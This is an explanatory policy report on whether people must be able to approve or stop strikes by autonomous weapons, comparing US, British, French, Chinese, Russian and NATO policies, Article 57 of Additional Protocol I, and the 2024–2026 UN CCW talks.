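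The record-keeping rule could matter as much as the rule on intervention. Records of why a weapon chose a target would help investigators after a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had to read code from a wrecked computer. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could over time supply data on how often weapons choose wrongly and how often operators stop them. But the records of a drone with no data link might be destroyed in the explosion, unless its designers found another way to save them.

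The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work against adversaries who adapt to them. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting this office's budget by two-thirds. The office could therefore have too few people to run the realistic tests that a law required.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Under the directive, a weapon must be able to both select and engage targets to count as autonomous. Because Schiff's definition uses "or," it appears to include a fire-and-forget missile aimed at a target that a person has chosen, which the directive treats as semi-autonomous. A broad definition makes it harder to escape the rules by relabeling a weapon, but it could also apply them to many missiles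 that have been in service for decades.

In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the attention from Congress but argue that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

### The 2027 defense bill and counter-drone weapons

The full Senate did not debate the committee's draft in July. BillTrack50 (2026) records that a motion to take it up was withdrawn on July 23, a day after the House passed its own version. The House version also dealt with autonomous weapons, but by ordering updates to the department's policy.

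Negotiators then worked from both bills to write a compromise, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8. It was not yet law on that date. Its provisions on intervention and record-keeping may differ from those the committee approved in June.

Parts of the compromise seek more autonomous systems rather than limit them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. "Kinetic" here means weapons that physically hit their targets, unlike jammers.

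Under the directive, an automatic gun that shoots down small drones over an occupied base is already exempt from senior review as long as a soldier can stop it, the same terms that apply to a ship's gun. New guidance on base defense would not by itself change this, because the directive determines which weapons need approval. The secretary would have to change or override the directive, or Congress would have to pass a different rule.

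### The stricter rule for nuclear weapons

American policy on nuclear weapons is much closer to consent. The 2025 defense act states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Under that principle, the decision is not carried out unless people act. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

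The Senate committee's 2027 draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," with no exception for cases where a machine's decision might be "appropriate."

Several of the arguments against requiring consent for ordinary weapons are weaker here. A president decides whether to launch rarely, if ever, rather than for hundreds of targets a day. The president may have only minutes, but that is still far longer than a sailor has to stop a gun. And one wrong launch could kill millions of people, so avoiding one may justify a large loss of speed.

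The commitment is not entirely secure because part of it rested on executive policy. Guidance issued under Biden's AI memorandum prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance," so the prohibition lapsed unless later guidance restored it. The 2025 act's statement of policy remains because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum, but it is weaker than the ban the Senate committee proposed.

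The Senate's ban would also leave AI a role before the decision to launch. It covers the decision itself but not the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. Requiring a human decision does not guarantee that the human has good information. A president could consent to a launch because software wrongly reported incoming missiles.

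## How do other militaries state their policies on human control?

Britain, France, China, Russia and NATO all promise some human role when a weapon chooses targets, but none of them requires a person to approve each engagement. China comes closest to requiring a veto, because a paper it submitted to the United Nations in 2022 describes acceptable weapons as ones people can suspend at any time. But that paper does not bind the Chinese military, and its definition of unacceptable weapons may not cover any weapon now in service.

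The policies differ in whether a person must approve each engagement, whether a person must be able to stop one, who may grant exceptions, and whether the text binds the military or only declares an intention.

### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), does not rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A commander who tells a drone to search a valley for one hour might therefore satisfy the policy, even if nobody can approve or veto the drone's choice of target.

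Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, a statement by British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called it significant that the government recognized a line machines should not cross, but criticized the lack of detail. The research group Drone Wars UK was harsher, calling the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness," according to Computer Weekly.

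Britain's best-known pledge is also vague. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government wrote that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It defines these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The pledge is very hard to break, because a weapon counts as fully autonomous only if the human role is too small for its context, and the Ministry of Defence judges what the context requires for the weapons it wants. In one parliamentary answer, the ministry ruled out fully autonomous weapons and then described the human involvement it would ensure when "deploying autonomous weapon systems."

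### What the British rulebook adds

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns the phrase into duties for the ministry's staff. It separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do, which is only recommended. Its aim is also more demanding than the 2022 paper's, because human involvement has to achieve "meaningful human control," the standard that campaigners want in international law.

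The rulebook does not list acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, so almost any concept could pass if its designers handled it responsibly. A team developing an AI weapon must explain where humans are involved in each situation the weapon is meant for and who is accountable, and must review this if the situation changes. It must assess each mode and level of autonomy separately and constrain the system's behavior, for example by area, time or function. It must also show that people remain in control of the weapon's effects and accountable for them.

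None of these duties requires an operator's consent to a particular strike or gives the operator a veto over it. The closest is a rule that if a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the military must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. That rule would prevent a second mistaken strike on a school bus, but it might not prevent the first.

Suppose the British Army wants a drone to search a valley for tanks without a radio link. The project team could argue that the commander's limits on area, time and target type are all the human involvement the context calls for. The rulebook calls for "special attention" to AI that applies force, but a risk rating determines who must approve it. Critical and severe risks go to the Ministry of Defence's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defense-wide body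 such as the investment approvals committee, and lesser ones stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project.

The rating should reflect the risk that remains once safeguards are working as intended. A team that trusted the software boundary around the valley could therefore rate the drone's risk as moderate, and no minister would need to see it. Under the US directive, the same drone would go to three senior officials whatever its risk rating. But a weapon of a type the US directive exempts, such as a ship's gun that used AI, could go to senior officials under the British approach if its risks were high enough.

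Exceptions are also easier to get than the word "must" suggests. A team may "tailor" the rules for an AI system that cannot meet a requirement if it assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note calls the rulebook an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that fall short to plan how they will comply. This is an honest description of a ministry whose testing methods are still developing, but outsiders will find it hard to say that a given weapon breaks the rules.

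The rulebook covers AI and distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones that only perform pre-programmed actions, so it may not cover the Phalanx gun, which Parliament's research office POST lists among Britain's automatic air defenses. The 2022 wording could still apply to the gun, since it refers to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

### Taking the human out "when required"

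Britain may soon change its policy. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported in 2026 that ministers were reconsidering the principle that people should always choose a lethal weapon's targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the paper that there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required."

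The 2022 text does not require people to choose every target, so the ministry could probably let machines choose in exceptional circumstances without rewriting it, as long as a commander set suitable limits. Making human involvement optional would be a much bigger change, because the text requires some involvement in every case. Carns's remark about taking the human "out of the loop" fits either idea. It could mean replacing consent with a veto when a ship is under missile attack, or sending out drones that nobody can call back.

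The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promises new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use. It also commits more than £5 billion over four years to autonomous systems, including armed drones to fly beside Apache helicopters and AI-coordinated swarms of uncrewed systems. A new rapid-delivery taskforce reports directly to the chief of the defense staff and has special "permissions and operating freedoms." It is unclear whether those freedoms affect the approvals in JSP 936.

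Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue that spending at this pace needs mandatory testing and more openness about how the military deploys its AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure also matters for the policy's wording, because without a count of wrong strikes nobody can show that human involvement was appropriate to the context.

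### France's "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons

In 2019 Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, promised that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. French papers for the UN talks have since defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that acts without human supervision or a chain of command, by setting its own objectives or by changing its program or mission without human approval.

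In April 2021, the French Defense Ethics Committee, which advises the defense minister, recommended that France give up fully autonomous weapons but continue to study and use partially autonomous ones, under conditions. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify and engage targets by itself, within a framework set by a commander who has assessed the situation.

France's category of partially autonomous weapons is broad. It would include the drone that hunts tanks in a valley without a radio link, as long as the drone kept to its orders. Under the US directive, the same drone is an unsupervised autonomous weapon. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia might also be only partially autonomous by the French definition, since nothing suggests that it changed its own mission.

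The French distinction covers one danger that the American definitions miss. Under it, the drone would be fully autonomous if it found no tanks and attacked a fuel depot instead because its software calculated that this would also hurt the enemy. France would require a person to approve the new mission, but not each strike.

France is less definite about stopping a weapon. In 2022 it joined Germany and five other European states in proposing a list of controls, which included the ability to deactivate a weapon when necessary unless this was technically infeasible. That exception would presumably cover a drone under heavy jamming. The proposal was also a submission to diplomatic talks, which commits the French military less firmly than an order would, and the ethics committee only advises.

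### China's five traits

China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It gives five traits of the unacceptable kind:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- Autonomy: nobody intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, there is no way to stop it.
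- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Few governments include the third trait, the lack of an off switch, in their definition. The trait's effect depends on whether a weapon is unacceptable if it has any one of the five traits or only if it has all of them. One trait cannot be enough, since lethality alone would make every rifle unacceptable. The paper appears to suggest banning only weapons that have all five.

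The table applies the list to three weapons from earlier sections. It assumes that the task begins at launch and that the published accounts of the drones in Zaporizhzhia and near Bakhmut are accurate.

| Trait | Harpy-type anti-radar drone | Zaporizhzhia drone | Bakhmut test drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human role during the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
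| Kills regardless of target | No, it seeks radars | No, it sought certain kinds of target | Arguably |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |

All three weapons pass the test. Even the Bakhmut drones would have failed only if they had also taught themselves new abilities. A military would have little use for a weapon with all five traits, because the weapon would threaten the military's own soldiers as much as the enemy's. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so banning this category would add almost nothing to existing law.

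China's paper describes the traits on its list as basic ones and leaves room for more. But if a weapon must have every trait, each addition makes the category smaller, which weakens the case for treating the list as a starting point for negotiation.

The other half of the paper is much stricter. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this demands more than the US directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. That literal reading would also exclude the Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s.

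The Harpy therefore fits neither category. Its crew cannot suspend it, so it is not "acceptable", but it attacks only radars and does not learn, so it is not "unacceptable" either. Most of the weapons that worry campaigners fall into the same gap. "Suspend" is also ambiguous, since it might only mean grounding drones that have not yet taken off. China wrote the paper for diplomats and has not published an equivalent of the US directive that would show what its commanders must do.

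### Russia, Japan, Australia and NATO

In its papers for the UN talks, Russia accepts the need for human control but leaves each state to choose the form. It mentions making a weapon more reliable, limiting its targets, area and time of use, and letting an operator step in to change its mode or deactivate it. A veto is therefore one option among several. Russia also defines lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed devices "other than ordnance." A one-way attack drone is arguably a munition, in which case the definition would exclude the weapons that Russia is accused of using without operators.

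Japan's defense ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. The guidelines sort projects by risk and rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons with no human involvement. They govern development, not operations, so they don't settle what an operator must be able to do during an attack.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) commits Defence to a risk-based approach that keeps individuals accountable for decisions made with AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, summarizes the policy's three requirements as lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. But an article on the site argues that the policy does not yet specify what standard commanders must meet when software recommends a strike.

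NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as The Cove quotes them. Another principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It closely resembles the American AI principle on deactivation, and neither sets a deadline for stopping the system.

### The policies side by side

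| Policy | Must a person approve each engagement? | Must a person be able to stop one? | Who may grant exceptions? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 directive | No | Only if the weapon is to count as operator-supervised | The deputy secretary can waive senior review, but not the rule on human judgment | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| United Kingdom, 2022 policy and 2024 rulebook | No | No; limits set in advance can be enough | Project teams can tailor the rules; higher risks need approval from senior officials or ministers | Yes, within the ministry, which can rewrite it |
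| France, UN papers since 2021 | No, but a person must approve a change of mission | The weapon should allow deactivation where feasible | Not stated | Declares a position |
| China, 2022 UN paper | No | Yes, for "acceptable" weapons | Not stated | Declares a position |
| Russia, UN papers | No | No; this is one option | Each state chooses its own form of control | Declares a position |
| Australia, 2026 policy | No settled standard | No settled standard | Not settled | Sets department policy, with little operational detail |
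| NATO, principles of 2021 and 2024 | No | Operators should be able to deactivate systems that misbehave | Not stated | Commits members politically |

The American and British texts bind their militaries most firmly, and they also most clearly allow weapons without a veto. This may be because a government that has to apply its own rule to ships' guns and anti-radar missiles has a reason to allow them. China, by contrast, could promise that people will be able to suspend any acceptable weapon without saying which of its weapons comply.

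### Involvement, judgment and control

The three main terms, "involvement," "judgment" and "control," mean different things. Suppose an engineer trains a drone to recognize tanks, a commander sends it to search a valley, and an operator watches its video but cannot call it off. All three people are involved, and the commander has exercised judgment about the use of force. Nobody controls which tank the drone hits, although the commander controls where it searches.

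"Involvement" is the weakest of the terms, since people can be involved in something without being able to change it. It can also come at any stage. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, apply it to a system's whole life, and British ministers have promised it from development to deployment. This is an advantage because an engineer who removes a software flaw may prevent more wrong strikes than an operator with four seconds to react. But a ministry could count work by engineers and lawyers as a substitute for having someone watch the attack.

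The American term, "judgment," requires somebody to weigh whether to use force, but does not require that the person still be able to act on a change of mind. A commander may carefully decide to launch a drone and learn an hour later that refugees have entered the target area. If the drone has no communications link, the commander cannot call it back but has still exercised judgment.

"Control" comes closest to implying a veto, because it suggests that a different decision by the person would change the outcome. But people can also control a weapon by setting limits before launch, which does not require a veto afterward. Translation further complicates the term, because the French *contrôle* often means checking something rather than directing it.

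JSP 936 treats involvement as the means and control as the end. The Cove describes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight," which sounds more like watching than either involvement or control does. JSP 936 is stronger than the 2022 wording if officials take the goal of control seriously, because they would have to reject a weapon whose operator was busy but had no control over it. It adds little if they assume that whatever involvement they judged appropriate must have achieved control.

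NATO and Britain both use the word "responsibility" in their policies, which establishes who is accountable for a strike but not who could have prevented it. For example, a colonel may accept full responsibility for a drone that nobody can recall.

### Rejecting "fully autonomous" weapons

These definitions allow a state to reject "fully autonomous" weapons while fielding weapons that choose their own targets. In the United States, for example, a drone that searches a valley for tanks without a radio link is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. In Britain it is not fully autonomous if the ministry thinks the commander's limits suit the context. In France it is partially autonomous. In China it falls between the country's two categories, and in Russia it may be a munition and therefore not an autonomous weapon.

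British drone doctrine from 2017 defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction," which would have excluded every weapon then in service. JSP 936 later made the British definition less demanding. It describes an autonomous system as one that can choose a course of action from goals people set, without depending on human oversight, though oversight may still be present. This is much closer to the American definition and makes British documents easier to compare with others. The UN pledge is no easier to compare, because it concerns "fully" autonomous weapons and so has its own definition.

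It is reasonable not to ban everything the US directive calls autonomous, because such a ban would cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, which even critics of autonomous weapons mostly accept. The directive instead defines autonomous weapons broadly and exempts some of them from review, so readers can see what the exemptions are. A narrow definition has a similar effect but doesn't list the weapons it leaves out.

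### Where policy and practice part

Wording this loose makes it hard to show that a military has broken its own policy. Russia tells diplomats that it accepts human control, but the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antenna through which anyone could have stopped it. Russia counts limits on a weapon's targets and area as control in its papers, and somebody reportedly programmed this drone with a destination and kinds of target to look for. Russia could therefore argue that the drone was under human control throughout. The strike may have been unlawful for other reasons, such as the choice of a gas station in a city.

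Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous operation is more specific, so it is easier to break, and the reported test near Bakhmut may have broken it.

Coalitions create another gap, because an officer bound by one country's policy may use another country's software. The article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives a recommended target from a model that an ally supplied. The commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. According to the article, Australians deployed with allies in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the tool.

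The strike in the story needs this commander's consent, which gives more control than a veto, and it turns out well. But nobody in Australia decided how much checking should happen in the 90 seconds. The article suggests requiring a second officer's approval for riskier strikes and having the legal officer ask whether the target would be lawful on the evidence available without the AI.

Under JSP 936, when British forces use AI that another country developed, a senior official responsible for AI ethics must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI with allies or exports it. The official then only "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible," that the recipients will use it in line with that policy.

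## Does international law require that a person be able to stop an attack?

Existing international law requires attackers to stop an attack once they learn that it would be unlawful, but it does not clearly require them to use a weapon they can stop. Draft rules discussed at the United Nations come closer to requiring a veto, but a UN conference in November 2026 ended without an agreement to turn them into a treaty.

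### The duty to cancel an attack

Three rules in the law of war are most relevant to this question. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target fighters and military objects but not civilians or their property. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, for example by checking what a target is and choosing a weapon that will do less damage around it.

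Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains all three. Article 57 covers precautions, and its paragraph 2(b) is the closest existing law comes to a rule about vetoes. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator who has approved a strike on an army truck and then sees that it is a school bus must therefore call it off.

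About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, France, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, considers the duty to cancel to be part of customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. The ICRC's version of the customary rule is slightly less strict, because it requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel such an attack.

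### Does the duty imply a veto?

The Protocol doesn't mention autonomous weapons, so anyone who finds a veto in Article 57 has to argue for it in steps:

1. The duty to cancel continues after launch, because new facts can become apparent at any time until impact.
2. The duty applies whatever weapon the attacker uses.
3. Attackers cannot fulfill the duty if they have no way to stop the weapon.
4. Only a person can judge whether a target is lawful and whether the harm would be excessive.
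5. A person must therefore be able to stop every attack until impact.

The first two steps are fairly secure. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol explains that the duty falls mainly on the people who carry out an attack, and they are often the ones who notice that something has changed. The rest of the argument has more problems.

The duty to cancel an attack arises only when a relevant fact becomes apparent to somebody. The Israeli Harpy has no camera, so its crew will never see a school bus beside the target radar. On a narrow reading, the crew therefore never has a duty to cancel, and a military could avoid the duty by leaving cameras off its drones.

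Other parts of Article 57 require planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons. If a commander has two suitable drones and only one can send back video and obey an abort order, the commander may have to use that one in a town, though either might be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea. This is a duty to prefer a weapon with a veto where the veto would help, which is weaker than a duty to always have one.

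It is also unclear whether something can become apparent to a drone. Its software might calculate that the object ahead is probably a bus and attack anyway, because nobody programmed it to stop for buses. No person would have known about the bus, even though the military's own weapon held that information. This looks more like a failure by the people who designed and tested the drone than a failure to cancel the attack.

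Another problem is that a machine might be able to cancel the attack itself. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel an attack, whereas the paragraph before it is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack." A drone that turned away when it recognized an ambulance would have cancelled the attack, perhaps faster than an operator could. People would still be responsible for the result. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN draft from December, states that the law of war imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines," but a person may be able to fulfill a duty by using a machine that works well.

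Software is better suited to recognizing an ambulance than to judging whether harm has become excessive, because that judgment depends on the military advantage, which can change while the drone is flying. Destroying a bridge may have great military value before an enemy column crosses it and almost none afterward. A commander could program the drone not to strike when more than a few people are nearby, but that limit would not account for the change in the bridge's value.

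The hardest objection to the argument is that armies have long used weapons they cannot recall, and few lawyers think artillery shells are illegal for that reason. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so. On this reading, Article 57 governs when people must use a veto they already have but does not require anyone to give them one.

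Using a drone that searches for six hours is harder to justify than firing a shell, because in that time a school can open or a unit can surrender. Launching the drone without a way to recall it seems hard to reconcile with the duty of "constant care" if a recallable drone was available, though a commander facing heavy jamming may not have had one.

The argument also depends on what counts as one attack. If ten drones searching a valley are carrying out a single attack, a commander who learns that the first has hit a bus must suspend the rest if possible. The commander then needs a way to deactivate the other nine, but not a veto over each strike. If each strike is a separate attack, the relevant facts may appear only in the last few seconds. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law assumes each attack follows from a distinct decision, an assumption that fits poorly with swarms that have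 no central point of control.

Article 57 therefore seems to require people to use a veto when they have one, and sometimes to choose a weapon that gives them one. It does not seem to require a veto over every weapon.

Russia is bound by the Protocol, but if the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, nobody in a position to stop it could have learned that three civilians were in danger. A prosecutor would probably do better to ask why planners sent a drone to a gas station in a city when nobody could stop it. Even then, Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a conviction would be unlikely if the weapon caused deaths its commander did not foresee, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

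### How the Red Cross and the United States read the law

The ICRC does not claim that existing law always requires a veto. Its delegate told UN talks in Geneva, held from August 31 to September 4, 2026, that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate said the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, and added that Switzerland, Ireland, France and others had made the same point.

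This reading still requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. If that is true of a particular weapon, its users will struggle to comply with the law even if they can switch it off.

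The ICRC wants new rules that would clarify the law and in places tighten it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. To show the risk of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to carry troops but may be back in civilian use before the strike. An operator with a veto might notice the change. The ICRC's rule would protect the bus even without a link to an operator, because autonomous weapons would not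 be allowed to target buses at all.

The United States is not bound by Article 57 but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* treats the rules on attacks as duties of the people using a weapon, so the weapon itself does not have to be able to judge proportionality as long as they do.

The United States applied this view in Geneva, according to other delegations' remarks in the transcript. Pakistan said the Americans had proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before using the weapon. Israel said they also wanted people to weigh the circumstances in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. Under this approach, a commander's careful decision to launch could satisfy the law, which is also how the Pentagon's own directive works.

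Pakistan objected that the American approach treats taking care as equivalent to being able to act. Its delegate argued that under this approach, a commander who acted diligently would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing." Pakistan wants people to remain able to act on their judgment.

Israel went further than the United States and argued that the law requires a lawful result, not a particular way of making decisions. It also rejected the idea that a human must determine, each time a weapon is used, that it will comply with the law. This would leave even less legal basis for a veto, because the law would not require one for a weapon that reliably hit only lawful targets.

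A country's position on human intervention does not depend only on whether it joined the Protocol. Pakistan has not ratified it but wants people to keep the power to intervene. Britain is a party but said at the talks that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military may need. It reads Article 57 as requiring judgments about expected harm and military advantage, which armed forces put into effect through controls on the weapon and its use.

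### From guiding principles to a draft text

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, none of which requires an operator to be able to stop a strike. The principles affirm that the law of war applies fully and that people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. They also call for "human-machine interaction" to ensure that use is lawful, but allow it to take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life.

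A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of a new agreement. In 2025 the group's Dutch chair asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." As one way to achieve this, states "should" ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody could contact would comply if a timer destroyed it after an hour, even though it could hit the wrong target in the first ten minutes.

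A revised draft followed in July 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four components of human control in it:

- A responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is legal and ethical.
- Limits on the scale of an operation, its area and duration, the types of target and the number of engagements.
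- Assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission.
- An ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

In the final week of talks, delegates argued over whether people must still be able to act after launch, and the proposals recorded in the transcript differed on this.

| Proposal | What people must do | What they must be able to do after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's compromise | Determine from the expected effects that the attack will be lawful | Possibly nothing, if they decided before launch |
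| Ireland | Make the necessary legal judgments | Give effect to those judgments throughout the weapon's operation |
| Norway | The same, and reassess when changing circumstances require it | Apply the new judgment to the weapon |
| Israel | Exercise control directly or indirectly | Nothing specific, as long as the use is lawful |

Norway based its proposal on Article 57. Its delegate argued that a decision before activation may sometimes be enough, but that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan added that the chair's wording could let a state satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could then restrain the weapon.

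Singapore replied that applying human judgment throughout a weapon's operation implies constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. An air-defense system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

Norway denied that the wording required constant control. It read the wording to mean that people must be able to apply a judgment to the weapon only when the law requires them to make one. This answers much of Singapore's objection. If nothing relevant changes during the few seconds in which a ship's gun fires, the crew has nothing to reassess. But relevant facts could change while a drone searches a valley for six hours, so Norway's wording would make it hard to justify sending one that nobody can contact.

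States even disagreed about the order of the words. Israel supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because readers might think the original phrase required people to supervise a weapon continuously. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" in front of it could include a machine controlling itself.

### The report that governments adopted

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on September 4. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later told governments that the report requires control and human judgment, and describes how people exercise them and what measures can help. His summary did not mention deactivation. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

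Some of the losses concerned matters other than human control. A paragraph in the December draft had asked states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. An earlier United Nations transcript records that the chair dropped it because delegations could not agree whether to use "shall" or "should."

The report is a list of elements for a possible agreement, so it does not bind anyone. Türkiye accepted it only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Its delegate also said that the words "control and human judgment" do not require constant direct human control, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day.

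Its most detailed result is a description of the weapons. The text, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results, without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for.

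Under the UN description, as under US policy, a weapon is therefore still autonomous if its operator has a veto. But the UN description could also cover a drone whose operators approve every target, if its software could attack without them. The US directive instead refers to how a weapon "is intended to" function. The UN approach would make it harder for a military to avoid the rules by promising to use a weapon that can attack on its own only in a restricted mode.

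The chair also said that a weapon is autonomous if it picks objects from a category, such as "tanks in this valley," but not if it engages a specific group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified. This matches the American distinction and leaves the same doubt about a formation that has scattered.

*EJIL: Talk!* also points out that the description covers weapons and technology "operating together," so it may include a sensor or computer that only sometimes helps to choose a target. It could be impossible to list the parts of a networked weapon in advance. An obligation to deactivate "the system" might then be hard to apply, because if one drone were switched off, the software could still assign its target to another.

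### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. More than 70 states already supported using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. The legal news site Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

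The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing law of war covers the weapons, and Israel had also argued at the expert talks that existing law was sufficient.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan for a binding protocol was weakened within a week. Løvold favors a treaty and openly criticizes both countries. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating the protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Friday night, supporters had accepted an "instrument" that could mix binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" the instrument and to include "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the reference to prohibitions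 and restrictions was gone.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument. Governments will decide only afterward whether it should bind them. The group's mandate does not commit governments to include a veto, or even a ban on any type of autonomous weapon.

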